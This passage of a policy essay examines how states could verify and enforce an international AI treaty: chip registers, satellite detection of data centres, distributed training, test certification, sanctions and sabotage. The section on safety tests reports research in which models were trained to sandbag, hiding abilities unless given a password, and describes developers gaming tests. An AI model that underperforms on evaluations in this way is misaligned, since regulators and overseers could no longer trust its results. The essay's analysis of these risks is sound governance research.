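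Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent layers of verification. Their report is a working paper that had not been through formal peer review. They expect that a determined state could defeat the technical layers until much more research is done. States could start using the layers that rely on people much sooner.

The methods are also meant for large projects, which the paper defines as those using thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so a run that slightly exceeded the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP could be too small for these methods to detect.

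The table shows how far each method had developed by mid-2026. The ratings come from the April review, except the gateway's.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number of chips and signs of tampering | Ready |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips and for how long | Already collected for billing |
| Power meters | Roughly how much the chips are working | Ready for rough estimates |
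| Software that recognises training | Whether chips are training a model | Works with honest owners; untested against cheats |
| Re-running declared training | Whether a run happened as described | Research stage |
| Confidential mode on chips | Which software ran | On sale, but too limited for a treaty |
| Network-recording gateway | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Design and software simulation |
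| Second processor that monitors the chip | Amount and type of computation | Design only |
| Digital keys held by several governments | That all of them approved a training run | Idea only |

The methods that are ready can show where the chips are and roughly how busy they are, but not which model they are training.

### Following new chips

Even if states registered every new chip at the factory, inspectors would have to check that the chips stayed at their registered locations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit random samples of chips, from manufacture until destruction.

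The formula for false records also works for missing chips. If 100,000 of the world's 20 million chips had disappeared, inspectors would need to look for about 600 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 had disappeared, they would need to look for about 60,000. Random checks are therefore good at exposing large-scale smuggling but would probably miss the theft of a single truckload. Inspectors would also need to confirm that each chip was the one in the register and not a copy with the same number. Researchers have suggested identifying chips by tiny differences from manufacturing, but according to the April review, this needs more work.

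### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding hidden chips, because they can't examine a data centre they don't know exists, and small ones look like ordinary buildings.

Satellites are best at detecting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Few other buildings of that size have so much cooling equipment. Smaller data centres can use the same kinds of air conditioning as hospitals, hotels and offices.

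The 10 MW limit comes from a single small study. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may have better images and can combine them with other evidence, so they can probably find some smaller sites too.

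The next table compares visibility with what each site could do at 40% utilisation. It assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide.

| H100s | Power | Visible to satellites? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
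| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years |

Satellites could help a great deal to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape detection would need many years to reach it. They would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a hundred chips could reach within a year.

These estimates are too optimistic if a government hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could reach even the highest proposed limit in under ten months. They stress that the range is very uncertain because there has been little research on concealment.

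Electricity records could reveal data centres that satellites miss, but many other businesses also use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW. Investigators could check that many, although the estimate probably leaves out some company and Chinese sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, but so do a great many shops, factories and offices. Inspectors could use satellites without anyone's permission, but they would need to get electricity records from local power companies, and a cheating government might alter or withhold them.

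Much of the evidence would have to come from people and documents, such as sales records, building permits, intelligence reports and whistleblowers. Nuclear inspectors have often depended on information from others too, as in Iran. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Training normally needs extremely fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while between exchanges. According to the April review, start-ups had used such methods over the ordinary internet to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

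The connection still limits what developers can train this way. If each parameter takes one byte, sending a 10-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes 80 seconds, which fits easily into 38 minutes. Sending a trillion-parameter model takes more than two hours, so the chips would be idle most of the time unless developers used faster lines, compressed the data or shared it less often.

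INTELLECT-1 was also far smaller than a frontier model, with 10 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the strictest proposed limit. According to the review, nobody knows whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

Low limits are again the easiest to evade. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Five groups of that size could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if working apart didn't slow them down, while reaching 10^27 would take almost 5,000. Their draft forbids linking groups to get around the limit, but inspectors would struggle to notice five small groups exchanging data over the internet. A network of thousands would be easier to discover because it would need many more chips and people.

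Cloud companies would have to share information about large customers, because a customer who splits a training run among several providers may look too small to report. States could also limit how fast chips communicate with one another, but the review finds that better training methods are making this less useful. The review also cites the communications scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His argument goes too far for today's largest models, which still depend on big data centres, but it is a strong objection to any plan that relies on finding such centres for decades to come.

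### Why safety tests are harder to check

A treaty that set safety standards would need all these checks on chips and several more. In its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, treats certifying test results as a separate goal from locating chips and ensuring they aren't used for large-scale training. If a developer reports that its model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, inspectors have to find out which model was tested, how the developer ran the test, and whether customers are using the same model.

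Inspectors can identify a model by the hash of its weights. The developer registers the hash before the test, and inspectors later compare it with the hash of the model in use. But even a small update changes the hash, so the treaty would have to say which updates required a new test. Developers also surround a model with instructions, filters and tools that affect what it does, so two companies could run identical weights and only one might block requests for help with a weapon.

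The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A developer can ask questions in a way that makes the model look weak, report only the most favorable of several attempts, or train the model to fail. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. Inspectors who looked only at the score would think such a model was harmless. They would also have to choose the questions themselves and examine how the developer had trained the model.

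Developers may not want outsiders to ask their models secret questions, though, because the answers could reveal valuable information. Baker and colleagues suggest running the test on secure chips, which would hide the questions from the developer and the model from the inspectors. Both sides could examine the testing program beforehand, and it would report only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, which showed that the basic idea can work. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break into today's secure chips.

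A fixed program also can't follow up on a surprising answer. Human testers can, but they would learn more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the testing, since operators could wipe the systems' memory afterwards. Both countries would then have to trust the AI tester.

Checking which model a company is running is probably the hardest part. Inspectors could pose as customers, but a dishonest company might recognise them and give them a safer model. They also could not test a model that the company or its government used only internally. A better method would be to record a random sample of real requests and answers, rerun the requests with the approved weights, and check that the answers match. This would require trustworthy records and a way to reproduce answers exactly, both of which are still at the research stage. The records would also contain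 customers' private data.

Small changes to a finished model can matter too. Adapting a model usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally, according to the April review. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is at most 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could perform in about three days. In that time, somebody could remove the safeguards from a model that had already passed its tests, and sensors designed to detect months of work by thousands of chips would probably miss it.

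A standard that requires a test is much easier to check than one that requires every copy in use to be safe. Inspectors could use existing methods to supervise the test in person. They would then have to rely heavily on staff, customers and national regulators to notice if the company later used a different model from the one tested.

### Openness and secrecy

Better technology won't help if a government refuses to let inspectors use it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without making it less safe. If no arrangement does both, states keep arming even when they would all be better off with a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had reason to worry, because American intelligence used UN inspections in the 1990s to listen in on its military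 communications.

The same problem could be worse for AI, because an inspector with access to a model's weights may be able to copy them. Lists of data centres are less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although each could have used the information to choose targets.

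AI inspectors do have one advantage, because a computer can examine secret data and report only its conclusion. Shavit and others have proposed using a trusted cluster for this, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspecting country supplies the chips, so it can trust the result, while the developer's country controls the building and checks everything that leaves. If each inspection could release only 1,000 bits, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take eight billion inspections. A trusted cluster would protect ideas less well than model weights, though, because an important idea about how to train models might fit into a few sentences.

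*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford University research group, describes a system that combines one data centre checked by both sides with simple monitoring devices in all the others. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would first need major investment. The report rates the prospects as much worse for AI in mobile military equipment, since few governments would let a rival examine their weapons.

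The Oxford report sounds more optimistic than the April review, which finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. The two are compatible because the Oxford report covers what states could build, while the review covers what they already have. The methods that are ready now tend to reveal the most information. For example, an inspector in the data centre could start work immediately but may see too much, while a gateway that sends out only hashes would reveal very little but doesn't exist yet.

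China and the United States would also have to agree on who carried out the checks. Baker and colleagues think states may trust an international body more than a rival's inspectors, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence agencies. As a compromise, they suggest that each country's verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement at home.

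Until the more discreet methods work, the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a crude but reliable one. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This reveals no code or weights, but the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment, which would give companies and governments a good reason to pay for better ways of checking.

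## What can be done when a country cheats, leaves or never joins?

An order to switch off suspicious chips works only if the owner obeys it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 article on arms control called "After Detection—What?" Governments had already run into it with the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships between the world wars. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) recounts that Japan broke the limits systematically and often secretly. Its cruiser Atago, for example, was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those that officials knew about or suspected.

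Members of an AI treaty would need different responses for different kinds of trouble:

| What happens | Who acts first | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company breaks national law | Its own regulator | Fines, loss of licence, prosecution | The regulator may not notice |
| A government fails to enforce the law | The treaty body | Advice and money, then penalties | Weakness and bad faith look alike |
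| A state cheats in secret | Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies | Inspections, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage | Proof may come too late |
| A state openly leaves or never joins | The remaining members | Incentives, loss of chips, sanctions, force | A state that never joined has broken no promise |

### How well treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research on treaties in every field. According to Hoffman on the website Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

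*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, found that the exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, which consistently achieved what their members wanted. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms also did better, and the brief suggests that adding such mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective.

That suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it isn't strong. Of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, the review could cover only those whose effects somebody had measured. Governments also choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them. They may accept tough enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, in which case their compliance would be due to their intentions rather than the enforcement.

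Downs and colleagues found the same kind of problem in more optimistic research on treaty compliance. Legal scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states usually keep their treaties even though they face little punishment for breaking them. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected change, and recommended help and openness instead of penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway, just as a school orchestra can rehearse less and still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

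A treaty is deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. One model shows why depth matters, using two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. A country that cheats gains for a while, until the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment was enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of cooperating. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and can't be applied to AI, but a deeper AI treaty would probably also need stronger punishment to hold.

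The historical record gives mixed support to the argument Downs and colleagues make. The first Soviet-American agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, froze launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. Downs and colleagues also cite research finding that the ozone treaty mostly formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make. But the nuclear and conventional arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect these cuts look deeper than they were, because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

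A treaty that required tests most leading developers already run would change little, and states would probably comply without much pressure. A halt to frontier training would require a much larger change, and it would lack the punishment that makes trade treaties work. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, another can raise its own in response and lower them later. The equivalent response to an illegal training run is to start another one, which would revive the race the treaty was meant to stop.

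### When cheating pays

A penalty deters cheating if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model without the required tests. Under European law, the largest fine for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales would be $300 million. If the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, it expects to lose $150 million and should run the tests. If the chance is 20%, it expects to lose only $60 million, so on average it would profit from skipping them.

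Penalties large enough to deter cheating are much harder to impose on states. Suppose a government values being first to build superintelligence at $5 trillion and thinks a secret project has a 20% chance of getting there. The project is then worth $1 trillion to it. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it. For comparison, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting. Punishing the winner might also be impossible, since a country with a decisive military advantage could ignore sanctions.

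Detection deters cheating far more if it comes early enough to stop the project, because the cheating country then loses the project's value as well as paying the penalty. If a project were worth $1 trillion and other states had an 80% chance of catching it after it finished, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 trillion to deter it. If they had an 80% chance of catching and stopping it beforehand, its expected value would fall to $200 billion, and a penalty just over $250 billion would be enough.

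These calculations assume that leaders want to win the race to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues regard it as a race that everybody loses, because the winner couldn't control what it had built. A leader who believed that would see no gain from cheating and wouldn't need to be deterred, but one who thought the danger was exaggerated might be deterred only by a threat larger than anyone could make. Much of the disagreement over whether states would keep a treaty is therefore about what their leaders will come to believe about AI.

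### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country that abandons an agreement needs to achieve what the agreement forbade. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, which would have given other governments time to react.

The leading AI powers would be much closer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States has about 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If each used a tenth of its chips for one training run, at 40% utilisation, the United States would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days and China in about 143 days. The American run would take about half an hour to pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

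A state that broke the limit would still need the right data, algorithms and engineers, and nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The real breakout time could be weeks or many years. Negotiators would have to plan without knowing which, and the shorter estimates would leave little time for diplomacy.

The draft's deadlines are short for this reason. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days (the chemical weapons treaty allows ten). If the executive council orders an inspection, the government must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A government that wanted to stall could therefore use up six days, not counting the council's discussions. In six days, a tenth of America's chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times the draft's limit.

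States could lengthen the breakout time by destroying their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of today's AI, and because they expect monitoring to catch violations early enough. Their plan relies heavily on that expectation, but several of the monitoring methods don't exist yet.

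### Companies that cheat and governments that let them

Most violations would probably start with companies. The draft requires each member to set up an agency that can impose penalties severe enough to deter forbidden research. National regulators have much stronger powers than any treaty body, because they can search offices, seize equipment and prosecute managers.

Official tests can miss deliberate cheating. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust pollution only while the test lasted. In 2014 American researchers noticed that the cars polluted more on the road, and about 11 million cars were later found to have the software. In December 2016 the European Commission began proceedings against seven member states, including Germany, for failing to set or apply proper penalties for such cheating. AI developers would have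 similar opportunities to cheat, and governments would have an even stronger reason to protect a leading domestic company.

The Chayeses' advice suits governments that lack trained inspectors. A treaty body could send such a government experts and money, and punish it only if it then did nothing. The advice is less useful when the government benefits from the violation.

Local officials are a particular problem in China because they often depend on big companies for growth and tax revenue. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to get cleaner readings. Other local governments under-reported pollution to protect their industries, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province that hosted a leading AI developer might protect it in the same way.

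The Chinese government can act quickly against a company when it wants to. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. They had already approved the sale, which would have been the largest in history. Foreign governments therefore have little reason to doubt that China could stop one of its own AI developers, but they would worry that enforcement depended on the leadership's priorities at the time.

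The United States makes exceptions for itself too. The chemical weapons treaty doesn't let members refuse a challenge inspection, but the 1998 American law implementing it lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Governments would seek similar exceptions from an AI treaty, since their armies and spy agencies own large data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This might persuade generals to accept the treaty, but a cheating government could then hide its project at one of those sites.

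*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building part of the enforcement into AI systems. Governments would design their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. For example, this could stop an official from using an agent to falsify a chip register. But other countries would have to verify that a government was using only such agents, which brings back the problem of checking which model is running.

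### From complaints to sanctions

If a government itself is suspected of cheating, other members would normally ask questions first, because many apparent violations are mistakes. If the answers weren't convincing, the executive council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The formal penalties would therefore work mainly against other countries. If either suspected the other of cheating, it would have to rely on its own intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, weapons.

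World trade law offers a partial solution to the problem of countries blocking enforcement. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the decision against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, a panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. An AI treaty could likewise let inspections go ahead unless every member objected. Neither the United States nor China would like this, and a determined state could still find a way out, as governments now do when they block trade rulings by appealing to a court that has no judges.

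Cutting off a country's chip supply would be the most natural first penalty, because it can't train large models without chips. This would work slowly against a country that already owns many chips, and would hardly work against China if Chinese factories can make the chips it needs. Remotely disabling chips would be faster, but current chips don't have a secure way to do it.

Broader economic sanctions have a modest record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 204 cases since the First World War and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was small, and much less often when it was large. Asking a country to give up a project its leaders consider vital to national power would be a very large demand. The political scientist Robert Pape checked 40 successes claimed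 in an earlier edition of the book and accepted only five.

Sanctions between the United States and China would also hurt both countries. In 2025 China responded to American trade pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers and weapons makers need. The US government soon looked for a compromise.

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, can each veto either decision. The council sanctioned North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, although North Korea had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, while it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

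Diplomats found a way around the veto in the 2015 deal with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that getting around a veto doesn't ensure that great powers will cooperate.

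### Countries that leave or never join

A country outside the treaty would have broken no promise, so members would need another basis for pressuring it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow only members to own or operate large groups of AI chips or the factories that make them. Members would refuse to export either to non-members, and would promise not to obstruct one another's reasonable efforts to stop dangerous projects abroad.

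How much time this would gain depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect that a coalition led by both could bring in almost every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. That seems reasonable for countries that depend on both powers for trade and chips. A coalition without China would have much less influence over China's partners.

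A member could leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. For the United States, this would mean giving up hardware worth more than $400 billion, assuming $30,000 per H100-equivalent. A government that had decided to leave would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, so the clause would mainly give the other members legal grounds to act if it refused.

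Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments, so a country that left would lose the use of its chips when the approvals expired. Members could build their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. All three would remove much of the advantage of leaving, but they would also let a rival damage a country's economy during an unrelated crisis. A hacker who gained control of the switches might do the same.

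### Sabotage and force

As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

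The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Technically, this would include a university that slightly exceeded the limit. The requirement that attacks be necessary and proportionate should protect the university, but the attacking country first judges for itself whether its attack qualifies, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The United States or China could then block any criticism of itself.

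The legal basis is doubtful as well. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Most international lawyers would not count training a model as one. The treaty's members also can't agree among themselves to remove a non-member's legal protections, because treaties bind only the countries that accept them and the UN Charter overrides other treaties.

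Sabotage and air strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Attacks on data centres could likewise lead governments to hide them underground.

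Some strategists think that states will threaten such attacks whether or not a treaty exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state might not bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reduce false alarms.

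Critics doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argues that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first. That state's leaders would have to risk war with a nuclear power over a computer project whose results were still uncertain, and the rival might not believe they would do it.

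They might also strike too late or for no reason. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outsiders may not see how close a project is, because a better algorithm is less obvious than a missile launch. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that an attack might only delay the project, since a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and continue on other chips.

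Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, and that critics have to offer something better. Large AI projects employ many people and have leaked secrets before. Still, the objections make MAIM look dangerous by itself. A treaty could make it safer by giving states agreed limits, better information and several steps to try before an attack.

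### Changes of government and slow negotiations

A treaty would have to survive elections. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and controversial treaties rarely get that many votes. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Presidents often make agreements without the Senate, but their successors can easily leave them. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

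American AI policy has changed just as abruptly. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask whether an American promise would last more than four years. China has no comparable elections, but its interests could change as its chip industry grows and the threat of losing foreign chips weakens.

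Negotiations may also take too long. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, with interruptions, on the START treaty of 1991. As of 2026, it has been only nine years since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI treaty that took as long to write would probably describe technology nobody used any more.

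Governments can agree faster if they limit what a treaty covers. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks. They left out underground tests, which had caused the arguments over inspections. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with measures that build trust and openness, then adding restrictions in stages. The early stages would be shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, but they could produce the chip registers and inspectors that a deeper treaty would need.

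### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that a binding agreement would restrain the United States but not its rivals. They write that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian governments would never consider themselves bound. In their view, nuclear inspectors could track scarce and bulky materials, but AI inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which governments would refuse. They expect rivals to use the pause to catch up with the United States or overtake it. They also fear that an agreement on "safe" AI would limit free speech, since countries disagree about what "safe" means.

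The difference between political systems strengthens the argument. American courts, journalists and whistleblowers would help expose an American violation, and a company could sue a government that applied the treaty unfairly. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would risk prison. Even if both governments signed the same text in good faith, American leaders would know that cheating would be much harder for the United States than for China.

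Authoritarian states have a more mixed record of keeping treaties than McBride and Thierer suggest. The Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and destroyed more than 1,800 of them while American inspectors watched. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that a missile Russia had developed broke the treaty. The treaty still removed a whole class of weapons from Europe for decades. Democracies also break or abandon agreements, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal.

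McBride and Thierer's point about access applies mainly to treaties that regulate how models behave. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, though they can't tell what the chips are doing. Free speech objections are also stronger against rules about what models may say, or bans on research, than against a limit on the size of training runs.

Supporters can also reply that rivals are free to build dangerous AI now. A treaty would harm the United States only if the country gave up more than it gained from rivals' restraint, after allowing for undetected cheating. Testing and securing models costs American companies little, and most of the benefit remains even if China cheats. A halt is far riskier, because one country that cheated successfully could take the lead or build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. The objection is therefore fairly weak against safety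 standards but strong against a halt that inspectors can't properly check.

Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for several American presidents, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if it exposed any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, so other states could discover it after three months and still have time to respond. The same site would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. If training runs of that size are dangerous, other states would have to find the site before anyone switched it on to meet Nitze's standard.

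## What have the United States, China and Europe proposed and accepted?

The leading AI powers have so far restricted exports, regulated companies at home and promised to talk. None has offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so no government has had to decide how much verification is good enough.

### American export controls without global rules

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration has held this position from the start. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's closing declaration, a general text on transparent and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, supported the declaration, according to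 MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) complains that international bodies have proposed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to influence those bodies' standards. The plan proposes instead to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and to press them to adopt matching export controls. It also proposes to explore location checks on advanced chips to keep them away from hostile countries. The United States therefore accepts verification of where other countries keep American chips, but the plan does not offer to let other countries check American data centres.

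In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration covers "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Those are nearly all the flows a safety treaty would need to cover, and the signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling. But they want to protect their supply chains and national security, and the declaration deals with sensitive technology and critical infrastructure rather than the safety of models. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, did not sign.

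At home, the administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so American officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems far below human ability. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Most proposals for minimum standards also include outside audits, but other governments could hardly rely on audits that a company is free to stop.

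Some members of Congress want much more. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a government testing programme before release and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more sympathetic. Domestic testing could win a majority there long before a treaty gets the two-thirds Senate vote it needs.

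### China's action plan

China supports international governance of AI, but it has said little about enforcement. Its main proposal is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports shared methods for testing AI systems and assessing their risks, common technical standards, and ways for countries to exchange information about threats and respond to emergencies. It treats the United Nations as the main forum. It doesn't propose a compute threshold, inspectors or penalties.

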